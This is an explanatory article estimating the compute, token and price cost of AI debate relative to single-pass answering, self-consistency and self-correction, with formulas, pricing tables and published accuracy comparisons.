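# The computational cost of AI debate compared with single-pass answering, and how to reduce it

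## How a debate runs and how model calls are paid for

AI debate is a family of methods in which two or more language models answer the same question, then read one another's answers and criticise or revise them over several rounds, until a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Researchers use it to get better answers from models and to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. For either purpose, debate costs more than the usual single pass, in which a model reads the question, reasons and answers in one call. How much more depends on the number of calls, how much text the models read and write in each call, and the price of that reading and writing.

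### One question, asked once and then debated

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) illustrates its method with a school arithmetic problem. The task is to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

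In a single pass, a program sends a model the problem with a line or two of instructions, and the model writes a few steps of working and a number. If the model doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies, for example, it answers 665, and nothing in the procedure catches the mistake.

Now give the same problem to two debaters, A and B, for three rounds, with a judge at the end. A round is a stage in which every debater speaks once, and the opening answers count as round 1. One message by one debater is a turn, and all the messages so far make up the transcript. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word; Anthropic's *Pricing* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Suppose that the question and instructions take 100 tokens, each debater's message 300, and the judge's verdict 100. The debate then makes these calls:

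| Call | Round | Speaker | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Debater A | Question (100 tokens) | Opening answer (300) |
| 2 | 1 | Debater B | Question (100) | Opening answer (300) |
| 3 | 2 | Debater A | Question and 2 messages (700) | Criticism, revised answer (300) |
| 4 | 2 | Debater B | Question and 2 messages (700) | Criticism, revised answer (300) |
| 5 | 3 | Debater A | Question and 4 messages (1,300) | Final answer (300) |
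| 6 | 3 | Debater B | Question and 4 messages (1,300) | Final answer (300) |
| 7 | – | Judge | Question and 6 messages (1,900) | Verdict (100) |

Suppose A opens with 595 and B with 665. In round 2, each sees the other's working. B may notice the doubled diamonds, or may talk A out of a correct answer. They repeat the exchange in round 3, and then the judge reads everything. The debate uses seven model calls instead of one, and 6,100 input tokens in total instead of 100.

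A language model must reread the debate on each call because it keeps no memory from one call to the next. *SwiftCache* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary chat as a series of independent requests, each of which repeats the whole conversation so far and adds the new message at the end. A debate is a chat with more speakers, so the text that each call must read grows with every round.

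### Debate for better answers and debate for oversight

Multi-agent debate is the version of debate that aims at better answers, and work on it usually starts from the paper by Du and colleagues. Several debaters answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or an aggregating model determines the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of the method and found no accepted definition. Du and colleagues want the debaters to reach a common answer, while some groups don't ask for consensus and others put a judge in charge. The review's working definition requires at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can oppose one another over multiple rounds. This excludes a single model checking its own work, one-way feedback, and a team of models that divides a job into parts.

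They also found that most researchers had settled on one design, more by convention than by comparing alternatives. Each debater reads every other debater's messages, copied word for word, and a vote decides the answer. This design uses a lot of computation because it requires about as much reading as a debate can involve.

Judged debate has a different origin and aim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says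 Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

The judge in current experiments is often another model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had strong models argue for opposing answers, with models of equal or lesser strength standing in for the human judge. On some tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. The paper is about supervision, so it compares debate with the judge answering alone. Someone who wants a better answer would instead compare debate with a single pass by one of the debaters. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five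 million model calls.

Different people pay in the two cases. In multi-agent debate, whoever asks a question pays for every model call it requires and waits for the rounds to finish. The company that runs the hardware uses processor time and electricity. People need to read only the final answer.

In judged debate, the developer pays for the model calls, mostly during training, and the judge's attention may be the scarcest resource. Irving and colleagues wrote that "human time is expensive" and proposed training models to predict the human verdict so that most debates would never reach a person. They also pointed out that the finished system can stop once the agents have stated their answers, without debating them. A user would then pay for an ordinary answer and wait no longer than usual. This applies only when debate is a training method. If a developer runs judged debates as a live check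 on a working system, each debate adds expense and delay.

### Reading, writing and keeping what has been read

A model call has two phases. In prefill the model reads its whole input in parallel. In decode it writes its output one token after another, and each new token takes another pass through the model. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text on small devices, splits the waiting time of a call accordingly:

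time for a call = prefill time (input tokens) + decode time (output tokens)

On those devices one more output token takes at least ten times as long as one more input token.

The reason is mostly a matter of memory. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch all the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set, and then do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for short inputs and a model on a single processor (a GPU):

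GPU seconds per token = the larger of pN / (bB) and 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the bytes the GPU can fetch per second, C the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it serves at once. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the GPU fetches about 3.3 trillion bytes and does about 1,000 trillion operations a second, roughly like an Nvidia H100. Fetching the parameters takes about 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds, so a GPU writing a single answer spends nearly all its time fetching parameters.

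Prefill avoids this because one fetch serves all the input tokens. Decode can share a fetch only among different customers' requests, and in this example arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 300 simultaneous requests. Providers do group requests this way, which narrows the gap between reading and writing but doesn't close it, partly because of the KV cache.

The KV cache stores the intermediate results ("keys" and "values") that a model computes for each token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when processing later tokens. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill builds the cache and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time loading parameters and cache entries. Requests can share the parameters, but the GPU has to load a separate cache for each request, and longer transcripts have larger caches.

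Reading takes little compute per token, but the amount grows with the length of the input. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, ran a Mistral model on two to four GPUs with inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and outputs of 500 to 2,000. The time and energy used for prefill, the stage where the model reads the input, rose partly in proportion to the input length and partly with its square, because the model processes each token in relation to all the tokens before it. Their fitted model also has a term that multiplies input length by output length, so a longer input can increase the time and energy needed to write each token. These effects don't matter for the treasure chest example, but they could matter for a debate about a long legal file, where the transcript may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

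Providers can also keep a KV cache after a call ends. If a later input begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse the stored results and process only the new text, which is called prefix caching. In the debate above, call 5 can begin with the same 700 tokens that call 3 read, so only 600 tokens are new. The match has to start at the first token. Krupp and colleagues ruled out reuse in their measurements by putting a random number at the top of each prompt, and a line such as "You are debater B" there would have the same effect.

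In ordinary chats with inputs of about 6,200 tokens, Hu and colleagues found that the first token of the reply came after 0.11 seconds with prefix caching and 0.72 seconds without it. But the caches fill up scarce GPU memory, and loading them back from slower memory can take longer than processing the new text. This helps explain why providers still charge for cached input and keep it only for a limited time.

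### What the developers charge

Developers bill by the million tokens, with separate prices for fresh input, output and cached input. These are the standard prices of three leading models at the start of December 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*:

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
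|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |

The dollar prices change. A promotion halved Google's until 30 November, and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for the previous Fable model. The ratios look steadier. Output costs five times as much as input for all three models, and cached input costs between a fortieth and a twentieth as much as fresh input.

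At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the single pass on the treasure chest example costs about 1.3 cents, more than 90% of it for output, while the judge's call costs about 1.9 cents, nearly 80% of it for input. A debate therefore tends to shift spending towards input, where the caching discount applies. If every text in the example were ten times as long, the input to call 5 would cost 10.4 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching, or about 5.1 cents if the 7,000 tokens it shares with call 3 were already cached. OpenAI also charges for storing cached text, at $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours.

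When debaters reason privately before each message, output may well remain the larger part of the bill. Many models now reason at length before they reply, and Google Cloud bills that reasoning as output. If a debater generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token message, all 3,300 are billed at the output price, although the other participants may read only the 300. Kenton and colleagues set up their debates this way, with private reasoning and a judge who sees only the arguments.

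Latency, the time from question to final answer, is separate from the total computation. Calls 1 and 2 in the table don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, as can 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The user then pays for seven calls but waits for the length of four. If the debaters speak strictly in turn, as in the game of Irving and colleagues, the user waits for all seven. Speed also affects the price. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for double the money, and halves its token prices for large jobs that can wait.

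### Self-consistency, the simplest way to spend more

Someone who can afford seven model calls could use them to ask one model the same question seven times and take the most common answer, instead of running a debate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes out its reasoning each time, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the attempts take different routes, but the procedure counts only the final answers. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. In their main experiments, they drew 40 samples per question.

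The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as two attempts that both end in 595. A simple count can't show whether two essays on the same subject agree. Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

Seven samples on the treasure chest example would use 700 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens, compared with 6,100 and 1,900 for the debate. No sample depends on another's output, so all seven can run at once and the user waits only for the slowest. If A and B are the same model, the first round of a debate amounts to a self-consistency run with two samples. The remaining five calls, and nearly all of the input tokens, are used for the exchange between the debaters and for the judge.

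## How rounds, debaters and transcript length multiply the cost

How fast the input to a debate grows depends on the number of debaters, the number of rounds and the length of the messages.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose n debaters speak for R rounds. The question with its instructions takes q tokens, each message m tokens and the judge's verdict v tokens. The debaters write at the same time within a round, and from round 2 onwards each one rereads the whole transcript, its own messages included. The totals are:

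- Debaters read nRq + n²mR(R − 1)/2 tokens.
- Debaters write nRm tokens.
- The judge reads q + nRm tokens.
- The judge writes v tokens.

The term nRq is the number of tokens used to include the question in every call, since each of the n debaters makes R calls. The longer term is the number of transcript tokens the debaters read. When round r begins, the transcript holds n(r − 1) messages of m tokens each, and all n debaters read it, which makes n²m(r − 1) tokens in that round. Summing r − 1 over all R rounds gives R(R − 1)/2, so the debaters read n²mR(R − 1)/2 transcript tokens in total.

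The amount of text the debaters write grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since they write each message once. The amount of text the models read grows with the square of the number of rounds, because each extra round adds another reading of the transcript and makes it longer for later rounds. With two debaters and six rounds, the debaters read a message from round 1 ten times (twice in each of the five later rounds) and the judge reads it once, whereas only the judge reads a message from round 6.

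Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive the same transcript term in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*. Their formula leaves out the question, the judge and the writing, so it works well for long debates but poorly for short ones, giving zero for a single round.

In this example, two debaters write messages of 500 tokens each about a 300-token question, and the judge writes a 200-token verdict. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it did for the leading models in December 2026, and there is no caching. A single pass reads 300 tokens and writes 500, so it costs as much as 300 + 5 × 500 = 2,800 input tokens. In a three-round debate, the debaters read 1,800 tokens of question and 6,000 tokens of transcript, and the judge reads 3,300 tokens.

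| Rounds | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price (single pass = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 300 | 500 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,200 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 2,200 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 11,100 | 3,200 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 18,700 | 4,200 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 28,300 | 5,200 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 39,900 | 6,200 | 25.3 |

At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the single pass costs about 2.2 cents, three rounds 22 cents and six rounds 57 cents. Going from three rounds to six slightly less than doubles the output tokens but multiplies the input tokens by 3.6. Input tokens account for 41% of the cost of three rounds and 56% of the cost of six. Each round costs more than the one before it. The third adds as much as 3.8 single passes, and the sixth as much as 5.9.

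The quadratic growth in rereading cost matters only in longer debates. In a debate of two or three rounds, most of the money still goes on writing messages, so shortening them is a better way to save than trying to reduce rereading.

### More debaters, longer messages, longer questions

The transcript term grows with the square of the number of debaters and roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Four debaters over three rounds use about as much compute as two debaters over six rounds (23 single passes against 25), because both debates produce twelve messages. The term can be rewritten as (nR)²m(1 − 1/R)/2, which depends mostly on the total number of messages, nR. For a given number of messages, fewer rounds mean somewhat less reading, because debaters who speak at the same time don't read one another until the next round.

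If the debaters speak in turn, each reads all earlier messages, including those from the same round. The transcript term then becomes nR(nR − 1)m/2, or 7,500 tokens instead of 6,000 in the three-round example, and the total compute rises from 9.7 to 10.2 single passes. Replacing the judge with a vote reduces the total by about 1.5 single passes.

In large groups, reading the transcript can cost much more than writing it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a cost of about $1.35 per problem for 30 agents debating over three rounds on a frontier reasoning model. That figure covers only output (30 agents × 3 messages × 1,500 tokens × $10 per million tokens). If each agent reread the whole transcript, the group would read about 4 million tokens, which would add roughly $8 at a fifth of the output price. The added cost could be much smaller in practice, because many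 of the 1,500 tokens may be private reasoning that other agents don't see, and the agents don't all have to read one another. Still, leaving out reading could make the estimate several times too low.

Message length affects both input and output costs. If the debaters in the three-round example write 250 tokens per message instead of 500, and the single pass stays the same, the debate costs 5.4 single passes instead of 9.7. Output turned out to be the more useful target in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026). The paper reports that pruning the debate alone "does not reduce the cost very much", so its method also cuts off messages in the first two rounds.

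A long question makes the debate use much more compute, but it lowers the multiple over a single pass. If the 300-token question becomes a 20,000-token legal file, the three-round debate reads 149,000 tokens, 140,000 of them copies of the file. The multiple falls to 7.3 because the single pass has to read the file too. Each of the debate's seven calls reads the file once, so the multiple approaches seven as the file gets longer.

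### Reading only the last round

Some designs use last-round visibility, under which debaters read only the messages of the previous round. Each debater then reads nothing but the question in round 1, and the question plus n messages in every later round. The debaters' total becomes:

nRq + n²m(R − 1)

In the example, the debaters read 5,800 tokens instead of 7,800 over three rounds, and 13,600 instead of 33,600 over six. If the judge still reads the whole transcript, the total computation falls from 9.7 to 9.0 single passes for three rounds and from 25 to 18 for six. If the judge reads only the final round, the totals fall further, to about 8.3 and 16.

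So the rule saves little in a short debate but a lot in a long one. With it, computation no longer grows with the square of the number of rounds, but it still grows with the square of the number of debaters. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) find the same in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* when they count the messages agents receive from one another.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a slightly cheaper version in which a debater doesn't reread its own last message. They are interested in a cost that a price list doesn't include. A model can take in and produce only so many tokens in one call, a limit known as its context window, and what a debater reads takes up space that it could have used to reason. Their formula for the remaining space is:

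g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

Here W is the context window and c is a small fixed overhead. With their averages for school arithmetic (q = 128, m = 320, c = 64) and a window of 2,500 tokens, each debater has 1,348 tokens left for reasoning when there are four debaters, but only 68 when there are eight, which is hardly enough to state an answer.

That study deliberately used small context windows, 1,200 to 6,500 tokens in the main experiments. Older models actually had such limits. *GroupDebate* (2024) used GPT-3.5, and its debates on competition mathematics failed with six agents and three or four rounds because the prompts exceeded the model's limit. Current windows are far larger. For example, Krupp and colleagues gave a Mistral model inputs of 200,000 tokens. In most text debates, price therefore probably becomes a problem before the window does.

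A context window limits the tokens in a single call, so a debate's total can exceed the window even when every call fits. Wu and colleagues report that three agents debating school mathematics for five rounds accumulated about 59,000 tokens, which they describe as beyond typical context windows. If that figure is the total their formula describes, it is spread over many calls and implies messages of about 660 tokens. The longest single input, twelve messages in round 5, would then be about 7,900 tokens.

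### When the models reason before they write

The sums so far exclude hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. If every call, including the judge's, produces h tokens of hidden reasoning that are not passed to later calls, total output becomes nR(m + h) + v + h and total input does not change.

With h = 3,000, a single pass writes 3,500 tokens and costs about 14 cents. Three rounds of debate write 24,200 tokens and cost $1.06, and six rounds write 45,200 tokens and cost $2.13. The reasoning makes three rounds nearly five times as expensive, but their cost relative to a single pass falls from 9.7 times to 7.4 times. For six rounds, it falls from 25 times to 15 times.

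Rereading now accounts for only 8% of the three-round total and 15% of the six-round total. As hidden reasoning gets longer, the multiple over single-pass answering approaches the number of calls, which is 7 for three rounds and 13 for six. Reasoning models therefore benefit less from shortening the transcript and more from skipping whole calls. This assumes that debaters reason for as long in later rounds as in the first. They might stop sooner if they only have to check another debater's working, or go on for longer if they face four conflicting answers.

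### From tokens to time

Processor time follows its own arithmetic. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimate it from token counts, extending to a whole series of calls the single-GPU reasoning that Erdil used. Every token, whether the model reads it or writes it, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The hardware fetches the parameters (the model's weights) once for each prefill and once for each output token. As in Erdil's formula, the slower of arithmetic and fetching determines the time:

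prefill time = the larger of 2PTᵢₙ / (NF) and GPp / (BNM)

decode time = the larger of 2PTₒᵤₜ / (NF) and TₒᵤₜPp / (BNM)

total time = prefill time + decode time

P is the number of parameters and p is the number of bytes per parameter. Tᵢₙ and Tₒᵤₜ are the numbers of tokens read and written over all calls. G is the number of calls, and B is the number of requests in a batch. N is the number of GPUs, and each GPU does F operations and fetches M bytes per second.

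Wunderlich and colleagues ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, and assumed eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and batches of 16. Each GPU does up to 1,248 trillion operations and fetches 1,555 billion bytes a second. On these figures an input token takes about 0.014 milliseconds, all of it arithmetic, and an output token about 0.18 milliseconds, nearly all of it waiting for weights. The worked example comes out as follows:

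| | Prefill | Decode | Total | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 4 ms | 88 ms | 92 ms | 1 |
| Three rounds | 156 ms | 563 ms | 718 ms | 7.8 |
| Six rounds | 560 ms | 1,090 ms | 1,650 ms | 17.9 |

These multiples are lower than the price multiples of 9.7 and 25 because an output token takes 12.5 times as long as an input token on this hardware but costs only five times as much. Debate increases input tokens by a larger factor than output tokens, so its multiple is lower on any measure that gives input tokens less weight relative to output tokens.

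With about 200 requests in a batch, arithmetic speed limits output as well as input, so a token takes the same time whether the model reads or writes it. The multiples then rise to 18 and 58, the ratios of token counts. A busy data centre therefore spends less time on each debate than a quiet one, but each debate displaces more single-pass answers.

The formulas probably underestimate the computation and time that long debates take. They leave out the time spent loading the KV cache during decode and the extra computation needed to relate each token to all earlier ones, both of which grow with the transcript. Wunderlich and colleagues also point out that software overhead and batching change real running times.

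The user waits longer than 92 milliseconds, which is only one request's share of the machine's time. The machine processes all 16 requests in the batch together, and each request gains an output token about every 2.8 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes 1.4 seconds to appear. A three-round debate with a judge takes about 4.8 seconds if the debaters in each round write simultaneously, because it still has to produce 1,700 tokens in sequence. If they write one after another, it takes about 9 seconds.

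Reasoning models lengthen these waits. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives typical times of 0.3 to 1 second per response for ordinary small models and 3 to 15 seconds for reasoning models with a low thinking budget. If thirty agents respond one at a time over three rounds, their 90 responses would take 27 to 90 seconds with the ordinary models and 4.5 to 22.5 minutes with the reasoning models.

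### Why measured multiples differ

Published figures for the compute used by debate range from about four times that of a single pass to about a hundred times. Most of the variation comes from the size of the debate, and some from differences in what the researchers counted.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) reports a computational cost at the low end of the range. Fan, Yoon and Ji ran a three-agent debate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited each response to 512 tokens, and counted input and output tokens together. Three of their six datasets consist of questions about images.

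| Dataset | Single pass (tokens) | Debate (tokens) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 653 | 4,034 | 6.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 618 | 3,446 | 5.6 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 764 | 3,348 | 4.4 |
| OKVQA (images) | 1,945 | 7,803 | 4.0 |
| ScienceQA (some with images) | 1,720 | 6,777 | 3.9 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 2,245 | 8,796 | 3.9 |

They write that debate uses three to five times "more" tokens. This matches the table only if "more" means tokens added to those of the single pass, so that three times more is four times as many.

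The range is about what one short exchange would produce. Let q be the number of tokens in the question and m the number in each message. If three agents speak once each, in turn, and each reads what came before, they use 3q + 6m tokens in total. A single pass uses q + m, so the multiple is between 3 and 6, and it gets closer to 3 as the question gets longer relative to the messages. This is consistent with the image questions, which have large inputs and the lowest multiples. The multiple on MedQA is slightly above 6, which would be explained if the debaters wrote more than the single model did.

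Yoa and colleagues measured much higher multiples with the same number of agents. Their debaters all read one another's responses over two rounds and then voted. On school mathematics problems, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the single model used about 400 tokens per question and the debate used about 5,600, or 14 times as many. Across three mathematics benchmarks and two models, the multiples ranged from about 14 to 20.

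For three debaters, two rounds and a vote, the formula gives a total of 6q + 15m, and so a multiple of at most 15. Several measured figures are higher. Longer debate messages would explain this, because the formula uses the same m for a debate message and a single answer. Differences in how papers count rounds could also contribute. Yoa and colleagues number their rounds from zero, so "two rounds" may mean two rounds of revision after the opening answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe one revision round, which makes two rounds if the opening answers count as a round. One extra round can easily double the computation in a short debate, so it's worth checking how two papers count rounds before comparing them.

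The largest increases come from debates with more rounds. *GroupDebate* reports that three agents over five rounds used 101 times the tokens of a single agent on simple arithmetic, and that four agents over five rounds used 90 times as many on school mathematics. The formula's upper limits are 105 and 180. The growth in tokens also appears to fit the formula. In *GroupDebate*, increasing the number of agents from one to eight over four rounds multiplied the tokens by 36 to 49, depending on the dataset, and the formula gives up to 42. Increasing the number of rounds from one to four with four agents multiplied the tokens by 17 to 29, against a limit of 28. The match is only approximate because these debaters read summaries of one another's messages, and the summaries also use tokens.

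A debate among only a few agents can also use tens of thousands of tokens. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question for three agents debating, compared with 400 to 1,600 for a single agent. The debate figures are estimates from stored transcripts. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, debate used 25 to 31 times as many tokens.

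Nguyen and colleagues write that debate expands input by up to 49 times and output by up to 11 times. These figures compare two ways of finding the best number of debaters, rather than one debate with one single pass. One way runs debates for every combination of eight group sizes and seven window sizes. The other tests a single agent at seven limits on the length of its answer. Both figures therefore describe the computation used in tuning a debate system, which its developer does once.

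Their average lengths allow an estimate for one debate. With three debaters, two rounds of school arithmetic and no judge, the debate uses 21 times as much input and 6 times as much output as a single pass, assuming a single answer is as long as one message. If output costs five times as much as input, the whole debate costs about 7 single passes. The input multiple is so high mainly because a single pass has so little input.

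Debate can use fewer tokens than a baseline that samples many answers. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compares debate with nine-sample self-consistency on economics questions. Debate used fewer tokens for two of the three models, presumably because the debaters wrote much less in total than nine full answers. With one Qwen model, debate used 6,160 tokens per question and self-consistency used 14,670. With a small Gemma model, debate used more, at 6,990 tokens against 6,090.

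*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) removes that difference by comparing debate with nine-sample self-consistency, matched so that both generated about the same number of output tokens. Across 23 small models, debate used roughly ten times as many input tokens. Its total token count was 3.4 times as high on average, ranging from 2.3 to 4.1 times depending on the task. Debate took 1.6 times as long to run, at 20 minutes per job (usually 100 problems) on two consumer GPUs, compared with 12 minutes for self-consistency and 5 for single passes. If output tokens were priced at five times the rate of input tokens, debate would cost about 1.7 times as much as self-consistency, half the ratio suggested by the token count.

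## Debate compared with other uses of the same budget

A debate can give better answers than a single pass even if the exchange between debaters contributes nothing, because a debate also includes more attempts at the question and more written reasoning, either of which can raise accuracy. A fair test compares debate with methods that use the same budget without any exchange, such as self-consistency, one long chain of reasoning, or a model that revises its own work. Early studies rarely made this comparison, and Wunderlich and colleagues point out that the first ones compared debate with single-model baselines.

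### What counts as the same budget

Take the earlier example of two debaters and a judge, with three rounds of 500-token messages about a 300-token question. The number of independent 500-token answers that the same budget would buy depends on what the researcher holds equal:

| Held equal | Independent answers |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 6.4 |
| Model calls | 7 |
| Estimated processor time | 7.8 |
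| Price, with output at five times input | 9.7 |
| All tokens, read and written | 17.9 |

The method of matching budgets matters most when self-consistency uses few samples. *Remember and Reweight* gives self-consistency and debate nine calls each, and also tests self-consistency with three and six samples. Accuracy rose at each step for all three models. Wunderlich and colleagues found that self-consistency levelled off at around ten samples. A researcher who matches only the tokens written may therefore leave self-consistency without a few useful samples, but going from ten samples to eighteen probably changes little.

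### Voting on the opening answers

Any debate that ends in a vote could use less compute by holding the vote after round 1. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured what the later rounds add by running five copies of a small model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B) on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical exams and common sense. They tried several rules for which copies read which answers. Qwen averaged 72.1% in a single pass, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a plain vote on the opening answers. Llama averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, respectively. The vote took five calls and the best debates took fifteen.

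On Qwen, the whole gap between the vote and debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Both methods average about 73% on the other six benchmarks. On Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. Debate made three times as many calls as the vote, so even a tie counts against it here.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each debater keeps a count for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its count. In each later round it adds one to the count of every answer it reads, its own included. Let pᵢ be debater i's probability of giving the correct answer. Their theorem has one condition:

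average of pⱼ over the debaters that i reads = pᵢ

If the condition holds, the expected value of pᵢ after the round equals its value before. A process with this property is a martingale. Identical debaters who all read one another satisfy the condition.

Suppose three identical debaters each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each answers correctly with probability p = 0.6. Each then reads three answers, of which 1.8 are correct on average. The expected value of p after the exchange is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3), which is still 0.6. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average there is no change. The accuracy of a majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8% to 64.2%, because the debaters have now all read the same messages and tend to make the same mistakes.

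The obvious objection is that the model counts answers and ignores arguments, so a sound derivation counts the same as a blunder. People who favour debate expect correct arguments to persuade more often than wrong ones, but the model assumes they don't. The theorem therefore describes debaters who merely follow one another's answers, and only transcripts can show whether real debaters do this.

Evidence from debate transcripts is mixed on whether debaters correct wrong answers. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual debaters barely changed from round to round. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debaters switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Identical debaters overturned 43% of wrong opening majorities, and teams of different models overturned 64%. In *Remember and Reweight*, none of the three debate methods reached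 10% accuracy on economics questions where most of the debaters (copies of Qwen3-8B) began with a wrong answer.

So an exchange can repair errors, but extra independent answers may repair as many. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* compares three debaters over three rounds with a vote of nine samples from the same model:

| Task | Single pass | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
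| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (correct claims) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Of the first four tasks, only common sense shows a difference too large to put down to chance, and there the vote did better. The biography score pools the claims of nine separate biographies, which may explain part of the nine-point lead. The extra reading in debate more than tripled the total tokens and, on this evidence, did not improve the results.

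### Revising alone

In round 2, a debater reads other answers and also tries the question again. To separate the effects of these, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical models for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, agents received the same instruction to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the "noise" condition, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from difficult science, logic and accounting subjects in the MMLU exam collection.

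| Questions and model | Single pass | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

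Self-correction did better than debate in all six rows, although debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and every row except the first is based on 100 questions.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen benefited more from reading solutions to unrelated problems than from reading solutions to the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic. Debaters also tended to follow the majority. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's debaters adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and their agreement reached 90% while accuracy stayed near 61%.

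Ministral's drop from 48.3% to 20.7% on GSM-Hard may partly reflect the limit of 350 tokens per turn. In pilot runs on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, 82% of Ministral's debate answers were unusable because the model reached the limit before finishing, and Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test alone. On GSM-Hard, the ten debaters wrote 3,384 tokens per problem. If that figure covers only the last round, as its size suggests, each debater wrote an average of about 338 tokens, and the limit probably cut off many of their answers.

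Much of the large improvement over a single pass in the table probably comes from voting rather than revision, since each self-correction run ends with a vote of ten. When Wunderlich and colleagues had one model repeatedly refine its own answer without a vote, it scored below a single pass.

### One long chain of reasoning

Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and asked it to check its work. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the single agent beat the ten-agent debate by six points while using far fewer tokens.

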